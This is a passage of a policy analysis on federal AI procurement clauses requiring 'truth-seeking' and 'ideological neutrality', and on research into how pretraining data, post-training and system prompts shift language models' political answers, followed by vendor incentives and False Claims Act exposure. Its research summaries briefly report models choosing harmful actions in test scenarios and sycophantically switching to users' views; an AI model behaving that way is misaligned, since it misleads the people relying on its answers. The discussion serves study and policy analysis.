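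Both associations proposed letting sellers rely on documents that developers already produce, such as security audit reports and federal cloud authorizations. Those documents help show that a developer protects its customers' data, but they are nearly useless for judging neutrality, because security auditors do not check which newspapers a developer left out of its training corpus. The Coalition also made a better suggestion, that GSA negotiate terms with the leading developers itself and publish a list of those it accepts. GSA has far more bargaining power than a consulting firm, and each developer would need to answer questions about its training data only once.

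The same problem is more severe for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A small company can adapt such a model for a use like health claims at a fraction of the cost of pretraining its own. ACT argued that the June draft effectively barred this, because the company could not prove that the original developer had embedded no ideological judgment. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026) also called it unworkable to pass terms to open-weight developers. Some of these developers may not know that a contractor is using their model.

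Palantir objected that it was irrational to hold a platform company responsible for another company's model. The chipmaker Nvidia, which publishes open-weight models, objected to putting obligations on publishers that never receive government data. Its chief of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

Andrews's principle works well for confidentiality, since a company that never receives an agency's files can't leak them, but it works badly for political slant, which comes from the model's developer whether or not that developer ever sees a government document. If obligations apply only to companies that handle the government's data, a developer that deliberately skewed its training data may have no obligations to the agency, while the company that runs the model for the agency has obligations it can't fully meet.

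### What survives in the final text

GSA's final clause, issued in late September, dropped most of the neutrality requirement. The contractor must use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" for factual prompts, giving priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. These are the elements of truth-seeking. The clause does not list principles, require the model to be nonpartisan or prohibit embedding ideological judgments.

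GSA went further than ACT had asked. ACT's good-faith exemption would have left bad-faith data choices prohibited, but the final text has no separate rule against them. BSA and the Coalition got the softer standard they wanted, though the standard is "reasonable" rather than "commercially reasonable", so a court might find that a vendor should do more than its competitors usually do.

The final text is the only version of GSA's clause that explicitly includes training in the duty. The duty concerns accuracy and requires only reasonable efforts, so it doesn't set a standard for every page in a corpus. But if a developer that sells directly to the government deletes economics papers to promote a higher minimum wage, an agency could argue that removing relevant research for political reasons is not a reasonable effort to train a model for scientific inquiry and objectivity. This argument looks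 strong if the deletion makes the model misstate the evidence on how the minimum wage affects jobs. It is much weaker if the model reports that evidence correctly and still recommends an increase, because the final text doesn't clearly prohibit political recommendations.

"Objectivity" might fill some of that gap. An official could call the recommendation unobjective even if every figure in it were correct. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, warned that an administration with a political agenda could interpret the remaining terms broadly. Anex-Ries still considered the final text better balanced than the drafts because it leaves less room for political use.

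For a seller that didn't train the model, "design, train, and configure" presumably means doing the parts it controls, such as writing a sensible system prompt and choosing a model with a good record on factual tests. Any commitment about training then depends on the subcontracts. Under the final text, the terms pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. A developer that runs its own model and receives the agency's prompts is covered. A developer that publishes weights for others to run usually isn't, and neither is one that licenses its model to a cloud company and never sees a prompt. GSA mostly accepted Nvidia's principle, so there may be no contract that requires those developers to make reasonable efforts in training.

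Contractors must pass on the clause's foreign-control terms for models released with only their weights, but not for "fully open" models, whose training data is public. This gives a small advantage to developers whose data anyone can inspect. The exemption doesn't depend on neutrality, so a fully open model trained on a slanted corpus also qualifies.

### Testing without a neutrality rule

The government kept its right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. Contractors must also supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles". The final clause no longer lists these principles, so contractors will presumably have to look them up in the order.

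The word "unsolicited" preserves part of the order's exception, since a speech against a higher minimum wage is not unsolicited if the user asked for one. But the order also exempts judgments that the user can readily see, and the phrase does not. A chatbot could therefore fail the test if it included its developer's views on wages unprompted in an answer about payroll forms, even if a notice below the window displayed those views.

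The legal effect of a failed test is unclear. The contractor has promised reasonable efforts toward accuracy, not a model free of ideological content, so a failure probably wouldn't be a breach in itself. But the government may now suspend use of the model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. GSA therefore removed a duty that vendors found vague, but it can still suspend a model for equally vague reasons. Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, made a similar point to Will. She supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means, and she worries that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose content they dislike.

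The tests don't require access to training data. In March, GSA had described them as tests of the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which would include any system prompt. A model trained on a slanted corpus could therefore pass if a reseller's prompt balanced its answers. For neutrality, the final clause works much as the narrow reading would, because officials look at answers and have no stated rule about how the developer chose its data.

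If the government terminates for cause, the contractor now owes at most 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order toward decommissioning the model. On a $400,000 order the cap is $100,000, so if decommissioning costs $150,000, the agency pays the other $50,000. The June draft had left the percentage blank for the contracting officer to fill in, and the Coalition had objected that bidders could not judge their risk without knowing it.

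GSA planned to add the clause to the Federal Supply Schedule in an update scheduled for November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contracting officers could use the text in new contracts as soon as GSA issued it, and they may add it to existing contracts at their discretion.

### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's spring 2026 clause covers both principles, unlike GSA's final text, and applies them partly through data. It encourages "curated data sources" and requires notice of certain changes to training data sources. Its remedies for a violation may include further training of the model.

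The clause's reference to curated sources presents data selection as good vendor practice, which is a better starting point than GSA's June list, which mentioned it only as a way of cheating. A developer that gives extra weight to peer-reviewed research can cite the clause in its defense, but the defense is incomplete. Better sources may still tilt the model toward one side of a policy dispute, and the clause bans systematic favoritism even if it is unintentional.

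Notice that a developer has changed its training sources would help an agency only in some cases. If a model's answers on wages shifted in June and the developer had reported replacing a news archive in May, the agency would know to check that change first. But the notice would not cover the corpus the developer started with, so a developer that had deleted economics papers a year before the contract began would presumably have nothing to report.

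More training could plausibly correct a slanted model. This would usually mean post-training, for instance on new examples of balanced answers about wages, because repeating pretraining would cost far too much for most contracts. Badly chosen examples could also add a slant, so the department would need to retest the model afterward.

Energy's clause must be passed down to subcontractors at every tier, so on paper it reaches the developer that GSA's final text can miss. In practice, contractors face the problem the Coalition described to GSA, which is that a consulting firm can copy the clause into its proposed subcontract but can't make a large developer sign. An Energy contractor whose developer refuses has to find another model or accept the risk itself.

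### The Pentagon's templates

Military offices can adapt the templates that the Pentagon issued on October 20, 2026, so whether a military contract includes questions about training will probably depend on the office that needs the AI. An office buying a chatbot for recruits has good reason to ask how the developer chose training examples on political topics, and much more reason than an office buying a tool to sort maintenance reports.

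OMB observes that sellers closer to the developer know more, and one of the templates repeats this. The observation does not require anyone to provide information, and a vendor far from the developer could quote it to explain why its answers about training give little detail.

A new statute may also limit what the Pentagon can demand from developers. According to BSA, section 1824 of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act will bar the Pentagon from requiring a clause in subcontracts for commercial products or services unless the clause appears on an official list. The limit takes effect once the Pentagon publishes that list. BSA argued that Pentagon officers ordering through GSA's contracts might then be unable to require GSA's developer terms, while civilian agencies using the same contracts would still have to. In a June letter to GSA, Republican senators Roger Wicker, Todd Young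 and Ted Budd had raised the related complaint that the clause made prime contractors liable for AI subcontractors that had no direct contract with the government.

GSA's narrower flowdown has reduced this conflict but not removed it, because a commercial developer that processes military prompts still counts as a subcontractor. To get enforceable promises about training from such a developer, the Pentagon may have to put its contract language on the list or buy from the developer directly.

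### What agencies still owe under the order

GSA's final clause does not release agencies from the order and OMB's memorandum, which still require contract terms on both principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" but told Will that GSA could do only so much while the order remained in effect. She thought the revisions reflected how unworkable the requirement is, "both technically and contractually".

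GSA could have included a neutrality term. In a January memorandum on overhauling its regulations, GSA (2026) wrote that its deviations could add language required by an executive order or an OMB memorandum. GSA later issued the final clause with an updated version of that memorandum. It therefore seems to have left the term out deliberately, probably in response to the comments.

An agency that buys through GSA can comply by adding its own neutrality term to the order it places. It could copy the ban in the executive order or reuse GSA's June wording, which refers to training data. Each customer may then impose different data rules on a vendor, which companies hoped a single clause would prevent. Some vendors will raise their prices or decline the extra term.

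The order calls for a contract term requiring the model to "comply with" the principles, and a promise to hand over testing methods on request is not such a term. An agency's lawyer could still argue that GSA's text is sufficient, because "objectivity" includes some neutrality and a duty to document tests for the principles implies a duty to comply with them. The second argument has some force, since it would be odd to require methods for detecting violations of a rule that binds nobody.

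An agency might also use GSA's clause and hope that nobody objects. This may be the most common choice, because contracting officers are busy and the clause is ready to use. The order gives vendors, competitors and the public no right to enforce it in court, so any pressure to do otherwise would have to come from inside the government, most likely from OMB.

The gap mostly benefits vendors. The order binds agencies, so a company that has signed only GSA's clause has made no general promise of neutrality, let alone a promise to choose data neutrally. The government might rely on G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States (1963), in which the Court of Claims read a missing termination clause into a construction contract because federal regulations had required it. Courts have since limited that doctrine to mandatory clauses that express a significant or deeply ingrained part of procurement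 policy. A requirement from 2025 is too recent to be deeply ingrained, and the order provides no standard clause for a judge to insert. The judge would first have to decide whether the missing term covered training data, and GSA's drafts from March and June would support different answers.

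## How far training data shape a model's political answers

A rule about a model's answers gives developers a reason to change their training data only if the data affect the answers and no easier method would work. The data do affect the answers. Researchers have changed models' political answers by adding text during pretraining and, with much less effort, by adding a few dozen examples in post-training. But it is doubtful that no easier method would work, at least for ideological neutrality, because a short set of instructions can change a model's stated politics much more than switching to another company's model would. The effect of instructions can weaken over a long conversation, though, and they can't teach a model facts that were missing from its training data.

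### Corpora and models lean the same way

In an early experiment, Feng and colleagues (2023, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora with different political leanings. The models' answers shifted toward the leanings of the corpora. But a corpus made up entirely of partisan text is much more slanted than an ordinary web corpus.

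In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured political imbalances in the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They analyzed between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset and used LLMs to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" including everything that wasn't political.

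| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

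All six datasets lean left, but more than 93% of each is neutral. A developer could equalize the left- and right-leaning shares of Dolma 3 by deleting fewer than 2% of its documents, but identifying which ones to delete would be difficult. On a test set of news articles, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

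Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' positions. They gave each model 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, repeated each statement 2,160 times in varied wording, and grouped the answers into eight policy issues such as migration and welfare. They scored the training documents on the same issues. The average correlation between a dataset's scores and its model's scores was 0.88, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly.

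This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares patterns across eight issues and ignores the overall size of the lean, so a model could be far to the left of its corpus on every issue and still correlate closely with it. The pretraining corpora also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. OLMo 3's base model (the model after pretraining only) correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92. If Dolma 3 correlates with another corpus at 0.96, the base model must correlate with that corpus at 0.77 or higher, even if it wasn't trained on it. A close match therefore can't show that a particular corpus produced a particular model's politics. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations associative, not causal.

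*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) examined the issues in 32 US Supreme Court cases and found that models' leanings matched their pretraining corpora more closely than they matched public opinion in surveys. This rules out the explanation that models merely mirror the public, but the link with training data is still a correlation.

Ceron and colleagues concluded that filtering has only a limited effect on a corpus's political direction, because differently filtered corpora leaned the same way on all eight issues. The strength of the lean varied more. The Pile and RefinedWeb, the least curated of the four, differed clearly from the OLMo corpora on foreign policy and liberal economic policy. A quality filter that discards, for example, restaurant owners' complaints about wages may therefore strengthen or weaken a lean without reversing it. However, the study did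 not measure the effect of a filter directly, which would require filtering one corpus two ways and training a model on each version.

### Experiments that change the text

To show causation, a researcher has to change the data and hold everything else constant. The best political example is *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. The paper first showed that such text is common in training data. About 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open dataset, shared long passages with this news, and the share reached 24% among documents that mention certain leaders or institutions.

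The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or a random sample of the remaining web text. Every version received the same kind of English post-training. When questioned in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted documents gave a more favorable answer about China's government than the original model did almost 80% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the training had no effect. The other two sets also raised favorability, but less. At 64,000 documents, the version trained on scripted news answered that China is not an autocracy, while the version trained on ordinary web text still answered that it is.

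The matched comparison is persuasive evidence that the slant of the text mattered, beyond its language and subject. But it probably overstates the effect the same documents would have inside a large corpus, because they were added in a concentrated block at the end of training, in a language where the model had little other training data. An English corpus contains thousands of competing accounts of the minimum wage, so 6,400 slanted ones would probably matter less. Federal agencies that serve people in rarer languages have more reason to worry. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur.

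Neither Waight and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues retrained a model from scratch. A proper test would train several initially identical models on the same amount of text, varying only the political mix. It would repeat each run from different random starting points, to separate the effect of the data from chance, and include a control that removes an equal amount of nonpolitical text. All the models would then go through the same post-training, since agencies buy finished models. Waight and colleagues considered this design and called training many LLMs from scratch on different mixes "prohibitively expensive".

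In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how pretraining data affect a model's behavior, though not its political answers. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI systems. The first model's data were unfiltered, and the second's had most discussion of AI removed. The third's included extra synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well, and the fourth's included documents in which they behaved badly. In test scenarios, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model with the good examples 9%. After identical post-training, and with a standard instruction to be helpful and harmless, the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with good examples was still 25 percentage points.

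If political text works the same way, 1% of a corpus could have a large effect that post-training doesn't erase. But the experiment also shows that a model's behavior is hard to predict from its corpus alone. The bad examples raised the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, yet afterward the model trained on them behaved better than the unfiltered one.

Each run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. A version for political content, with three data mixes and three random starts for each, would need nine runs, or 180,000 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, it would cost $540,000, which a large developer or a federal research agency could afford but most university departments could not. Nobody appears to have published such a test for political content even at this scale, and the models that agencies buy are much larger.

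### Base models and their tuned versions

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version is much cheaper, because many developers publish both. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) put questions from a large US voter survey to both versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On their scale, the average strong Democrat in 2022 scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. The base models mostly scored near the center. After post-training, all three scored around −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat. Post-training moved Qwen 3.4 points left and Falcon 2.9, but it moved Llama, whose base model already leaned left, only 1.0.

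Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in *Only a Little to the Left*, using 88,110 responses from 11 models. The base models scored near zero and the tuned models leaned left, although the size of the lean varied considerably with the prompt's wording.

Post-training can also change which country a model favors. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven pairs of models, each a base model and its chat version, short accounts of conflicts between two countries and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles so that neither was always the aggressor. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 showed no clear preference for or against China, but the chat version favored China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in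 the direction one might expect from its maker's nationality. Seven pairs is a small sample, however, and only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China.

Base models aren't built to answer questions, which seriously weakens these results as evidence that political slant comes from post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop one base model because it answered "support" to everything when that option came first and "oppose" to everything when the order was reversed. The remaining base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. But a model that has a slant and expresses it erratically would also score near the center, and post-training might then only make the slant visible.

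*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reduced this problem by putting sample answers in the prompt so that base models would follow the format. Tested this way, two Llama 3.1 models and OLMo showed only small or moderate effects from post-training on most questions, although post-training reversed the lean on some. Ceron and colleagues likewise found that the answers of OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as those of its later versions, but less strongly.

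Erratic answering can't explain Qwen's result, though. In Bladon and Bent's test, Qwen's base model put more than 99% of its probability on the two permitted answers and still showed no preference, so post-training very likely created Qwen's slant. Bladon and Bent concede that other base models may have biases their test didn't bring out.

Swapping instruction data between models is a better way to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) did this with OLMo and T5, tuning each pretrained model on its own instruction data and on the other's. The resulting models resembled their pretrained parents more than they resembled models with the same instruction data. The study tested general errors of judgment, not politics, so it doesn't settle the dispute, but the same swap would be a fairly inexpensive test of political slant.

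Post-training may also change what a model says without removing what it has learned. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) found a pattern in a model's internal activity that tracks partisanship and that alignment training had left intact. Amplifying this pattern made the model write more partisan text, though the text sometimes leaned left when the researchers expected it to lean right. A model that gives balanced answers after post-training could therefore still be able to give slanted ones.

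### How few examples it takes

Developers can shift a model's politics with very little post-training data. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) puts the amount at two to three dozen pairs of instructions and answers. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, studied the effect in more detail, mostly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They wrote 200 economics questions and answered them from three viewpoints: free-market, left-leaning and balanced. The answers were dry, defensible and free of party names, and passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

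Training on the slanted sets shifted the models' answers on criminal justice, the environment and other topics that the training examples never mentioned. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers outside economics moved an average of about 0.19 to the right for one set and 0.17 to the left for the other. Some answers became extreme. When prompted for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning model generated an argument that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it.

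Even data with no political purpose had this effect. Fifty examples of human-resources advice, which treated workplace problems as systemic and emphasized the affected employee's perspective, moved the model left by 0.15. A vendor that adapts a model for an agency's personnel office could easily cause such a shift by accident. This would fall outside the order's ban on intentional encoding, but an agency might still reject the slanted answers.

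*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that tuning shifted models' scores on a popular political quiz regardless of what the tuning data were about. With Llama 3, economic scores shifted significantly in 75% of the control tasks but only 50% of the target tasks. A shift alone is therefore weak evidence that the content of the examples caused it. Graham and colleagues' result is stronger evidence, because the same questions with opposite answers moved the model in opposite directions. When they repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, an open model, the effect was considerably smaller, at 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left.

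A vendor could try to correct a slant by training a model on a small set of balanced examples. Training GPT-4.1 on Graham and colleagues' balanced economics answers moved it to the right. Whether that made it neutral or overcorrected it depends on the baseline. Mixing slanted examples with an equal amount of ordinary chat data removed most of the rightward shift they caused, but only about half of the leftward shift.

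Training for accuracy can also have political side effects. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examined reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training. Reward models that had learned to prefer true statements over false ones also tended to prefer left-leaning statements, and differences in writing style explained only part of this preference. The true statements may have carried other associations, or the facts may have favored one side on some topics. Either way, a contractor that makes reasonable efforts toward factual accuracy, as GSA's final clause requires, could make its model less neutral.

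The training method matters as well as the examples. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath, 2025) found that models trained on the same preference data by different methods ended up with different values. An agency that received every post-training example would therefore still have trouble predicting the model's politics from the examples alone.

### What instructions can do alone

A system prompt is easy to change and has a very large effect on short political answers. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They wrote 12 political personas of 70 to 250 words each to use in the system prompt. Each model answered 70 questionnaire items ten times with each persona and ten times without one, for a total of 63,700 responses. The prompt accounted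 for about 88% of the variation in answers on economic questions and 93% on social questions. The choice of model accounted for less than 3% of either.

The first two percentages are high partly because the researchers chose personas from across the political spectrum. The low figure for the models is more informative, because a model that resisted political instructions would have stood out, and none stood out much. Models can still have political leanings of their own. In another audit that Bućan and colleagues cite, the persona stayed the same while the wording of the questions varied, and differences between models explained more than 90% of the variation.

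Larger models may be easier to steer. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven open-weight models with 200,000 synthetic personas and found that the larger models' political answers shifted further.

But these personas were partisan, and an agency wants a neutral model. A model that argues like a socialist or a libertarian when told to won't necessarily be neutral when told to. Aldahoul and colleagues found some indirect evidence on this when they asked models to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter. Several declined to take positions, and those that still answered most of the questions mostly gave the same answers as before. If neutrality instructions have the same effect, they would mainly get a model to withhold its opinion. That is acceptable for "Should Congress raise the minimum wage?" but less useful when an official asks for a summary of the arguments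 and the slant is in which arguments the model includes.

Graham and colleagues also tried steering GPT-4.1 through its system prompt. Five economics examples in the prompt produced most of the shift on economics that training had, but the free-market examples had little effect on most other topics. This mostly helps a vendor, because a prompt about wages is less likely than retraining to change what the model says about policing. But a vendor may have to name every topic on which it wants balance.

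The effect of a prompt can wear off. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews experiments in which models departed significantly from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation. One suggested cause is that the system prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model processes. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed three models for 100 turns and found that they drifted back toward their usual tone. Models told to be cold grew warmer, and models told to be sarcastic grew gentler. If political instructions fade in the same way, a model would return to the slant it learned in training, though that study didn't test politics.

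Models also shift their answers toward the user's views. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models discussed contested claims with simulated users for five turns and kept the same position from the first turn to the last in only 31.5% of conversations. When the user had taken a side, the model switched to that side in 44.0% of cases. Models switched less often when users asked indirect questions rather than direct ones, but only because they conceded the user's arguments from the start. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites an experiment by Törnberg and Schimmel in which models gave less liberal answers once they knew the user was conservative. Two officials with different politics could therefore get different answers from the same model with the same system prompt.

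Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, comes largely from post-training, because human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. So a vendor whose chatbot must stay balanced through a long argument will probably need to change its post-training data as well as its instructions.

### The cheapest way to comply

A vendor's cheapest way to make a model more ideologically neutral is to improve its system prompt. If that isn't enough, the vendor can add a few hundred post-training examples. Changing the pretraining corpus is a much more expensive third option. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use alignment methods for censorship, argues that only well-resourced organizations can substantially change pretraining data and retrain a model from scratch. However, a developer may be able to change only the final part of pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit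 of their good examples by adding them only in the last 10% of pretraining, which a developer could do without repeating the rest.

The inexpensive methods leave the original corpus and much of what the model learned from it unchanged. They are enough to comply with the order under the narrow reading, but a deliberately slanted corpus might still violate it under the middle reading.

Truth-seeking is harder to achieve with a system prompt. If a developer has deleted economics papers on minimum-wage job losses from the training data, a system prompt can tell the model to present both sides, but the model would have to describe the case against a higher minimum wage from newspaper columns and campaign leaflets, and might well describe it badly. Letting the model look up the missing papers when a user asks about wages would be far cheaper than pretraining it again, but someone would first have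 to notice that the papers were missing.

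## Whether vendors have reason to change their data

A purchasing rule can affect a training corpus without mentioning it. If slanted answers could cost a vendor its federal contracts, the developer might decide that different training data is worth paying for. This is pressure: a change in a vendor's expected costs that makes a different data choice worthwhile even though no rule commands it. Under this definition, a step that makes a model's answers more neutral is worth taking if

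(p − q) × L > C

Here p is the chance that an agency penalizes the vendor if it does nothing more, q is the chance after the step, L is the loss from a penalty, and C is the full cost of the step, including any harm to the product that other customers buy. A vendor would normally try the cheapest step first. With invented numbers and a loss of $50 million, the calculation might look like this:

| Step | Cost | Chance of a penalty | Expected loss avoided |
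|---|---|---|---|
| Better system prompt | $50,000 | Falls from 10% to 4% | $3 million |
| Balanced post-training examples | $500,000 | Falls from 4% to 2% | $1 million |
| Pretraining again on a different corpus | $30 million | Falls from 2% to 1% | $500,000 |

The vendor should take the first two steps and skip the third, which would be worth its cost only if a penalty exceeded $3 billion. Post-training examples are training data too, so in this case the order gives the vendor a reason to change some of its training data, but not its pretraining corpus.

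The result changes if the developer is about to pretrain its next model anyway, because it pays only to design and test a new filter. If that costs $300,000 and doesn't make the model worse for anyone else, the developer has reason to do it to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. Any pressure to change pretraining data therefore mainly affects future models, and an agency is unlikely to see the effects in the model it has already bought.

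### What a vendor stands to lose

An agency has to notice a slant before it can penalize a vendor. GSA's right to run its own tests makes a narrow fix risky, because a system prompt written to balance answers on wages and abortion may do little for a question about housing. A vendor that doesn't know the test questions has reason to make its model balanced on all topics. But post-training can do much of that, and the tests cover the product as delivered, with its prompts and filters. Hidden tests therefore give vendors more reason to improve post-training than to rebuild a training corpus.

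Neutrality will hardly matter in many purchases. Vought noted in his December 2025 guidance that truth-seeking will probably matter more for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. He also allowed agencies to use vendors' disclosures to compare bids, if the solicitation provides for it. A developer with a well-documented corpus could therefore gain an advantage, but improving the documentation would be cheaper than changing the corpus.

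The Department of Energy can make a vendor correct systematic bias at its own expense. It can also record an uncorrected violation in the vendor's past-performance evaluation. Other agencies consult these evaluations when they choose contractors, so a bad one could cost the vendor more than the original contract. Under GSA's final clause, a vendor terminated for cause must pay decommissioning costs, but these are capped, so the loss is easier to predict.

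Sellers on GSA's Federal Supply Schedule have another reason to accept whatever terms GSA adds. Venable recalls that GSA once threatened to stop Schedule contractors from receiving new orders until they accepted certain changes, such as a vaccine mandate. A company that refuses an AI clause might put its sales of other products at risk. This puts strong pressure on sellers to sign, but GSA's final clause commits a developer only to reasonable efforts in training.

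The size of L also depends on how much federal business a company has. The law firm Baker Botts describes AI companies whose federal revenue is "a fraction" of their total but gives no figure. Some early deals brought in almost nothing. At xAI's price of $0.42 per agency, a hundred agencies would pay $42 for 18 months of Grok. The company presumably cared more about later sales. Military work can be worth much more, as with the $200 million Pentagon award that included Anthropic in July 2025. A developer may therefore protect a federal contract that earns little today because it expects agencies to become large customers.

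Integrators and consulting firms often depend much more on government work than model developers do, but they usually can't change the pretraining data. They can write a system prompt, fine-tune a model if its developer allows it, or switch to another developer's model. Threatening to switch would put pressure on a developer only if enough of its customers did the same.

### How a False Claims Act case would work

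The False Claims Act could make a penalty much larger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *False Claims Act Enforcement Involving Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Programs* (2026), the government must prove that someone made a false claim for payment, that the person knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and that the falsehood was material to the decision to pay. A violator owes three times the government's damages plus a penalty of $14,308 to $28,619 for each violation. A private whistleblower can also bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 cases in fiscal year 2025, according to Baker Botts.

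Each invoice can count as a separate false claim, so twelve monthly invoices would bring penalties of $171,696 to $343,428 before any damages. If an agency had paid $100,000 a month and a judge found the model worthless, triple damages would add $3.6 million. The vendor would reply that a model that summarized documents well all year was worth most of its price, even if its answers on wages were slanted. On a $1 contract, triple damages would be only $3, but a single false invoice could still bring a penalty of at least $14,308.

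Suppose a developer sells its model directly to the Energy Department after deleting economics papers from the training data to promote a $15 minimum wage. An engineer who knows about the deletion resigns and sues under the False Claims Act. The engineer can easily show that the developer made a claim for payment, because it sent invoices. To show that the invoices were false, the engineer could point to an untrue statement, such as an assurance that the developer used no political criteria to select data. Without such a statement, the engineer would need to rely on implied false certification, a theory under which an invoice can be misleading if it makes specific representations about a product and omits a known violation.

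The Department of Energy's clause would help the engineer because it has the contractor warrant that it developed the system using "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual answers, including curated data sources. Deleting relevant research for political reasons is hard to reconcile with that promise. GSA's final clause would make the engineer's case harder, since a developer could delete some papers and still argue that its efforts toward accuracy were reasonable overall.

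The engineer would next have to prove knowledge. As Baker Botts explains, the Supreme Court held in SuperValu (2023) that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed when it made the claim. A message reading "remove these so it stops arguing against the raise" would be strong evidence. An honest belief that the papers were unreliable would be a good defense, but a developer that thought it was breaking the rule couldn't rely on a more favorable interpretation its lawyer came up with later. NYU's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (2025) predicts that whistleblowers will rely on internal communications and that there will be disputes over whether trade secret protection covers particular datasets.

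A reseller that didn't know about the deletion would normally lack the knowledge required for liability. Baker Botts nevertheless predicts that whistleblowers will sue the company that holds the contract, not the one that controls the technology. If so, many of the lawsuits would put pressure on companies that can't change the corpus. A developer can be liable for causing someone else's false claim, but only if it also had the required knowledge.

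Materiality is probably the hardest element. Vought told agencies to label the relevant requirements material, and the Energy Department made compliance a condition of payment. But Trump required a similar label in a contract clause on DEI programs, and the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) argues that such a label shouldn't be enough to establish materiality without enforcement, such as audits or refusals to pay. Seyfarth, another law firm, says the label in the DEI clause doesn't address whether a contractor knew it was breaking the law. *The Civil Rights Fraud Initiative* (2026), a law journal comment, expresses doubt that most cases over companies' DEI policies would satisfy the tests for knowledge and materiality.

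If an agency keeps paying after it learns of a violation, that is strong evidence that the violation wasn't material. Baker Botts cites a 2018 decision, Comstor, in which a breach of trade rules wasn't material because the government knew about it and kept buying. A vendor accused of selling a slanted model could try a similar argument using Grok, whose federal use expanded despite the warnings Hickok describes. The argument would be imperfect because critics' warnings don't prove that officials agreed there was a violation.

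The act therefore gives developers a strong reason to tell the truth about their data and a weaker reason to change it. A developer whose corpus is slanted by accident lacks the knowledge needed for liability. One that discovers a serious problem can protect itself by reporting it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA's final clause requires developers to report a material violation within 72 hours. If the government keeps paying after the report, the developer has a good defense. The developer most at risk is one that deliberately slanted its data, concealed this and still billed the government.

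### Reasons to leave the corpus alone

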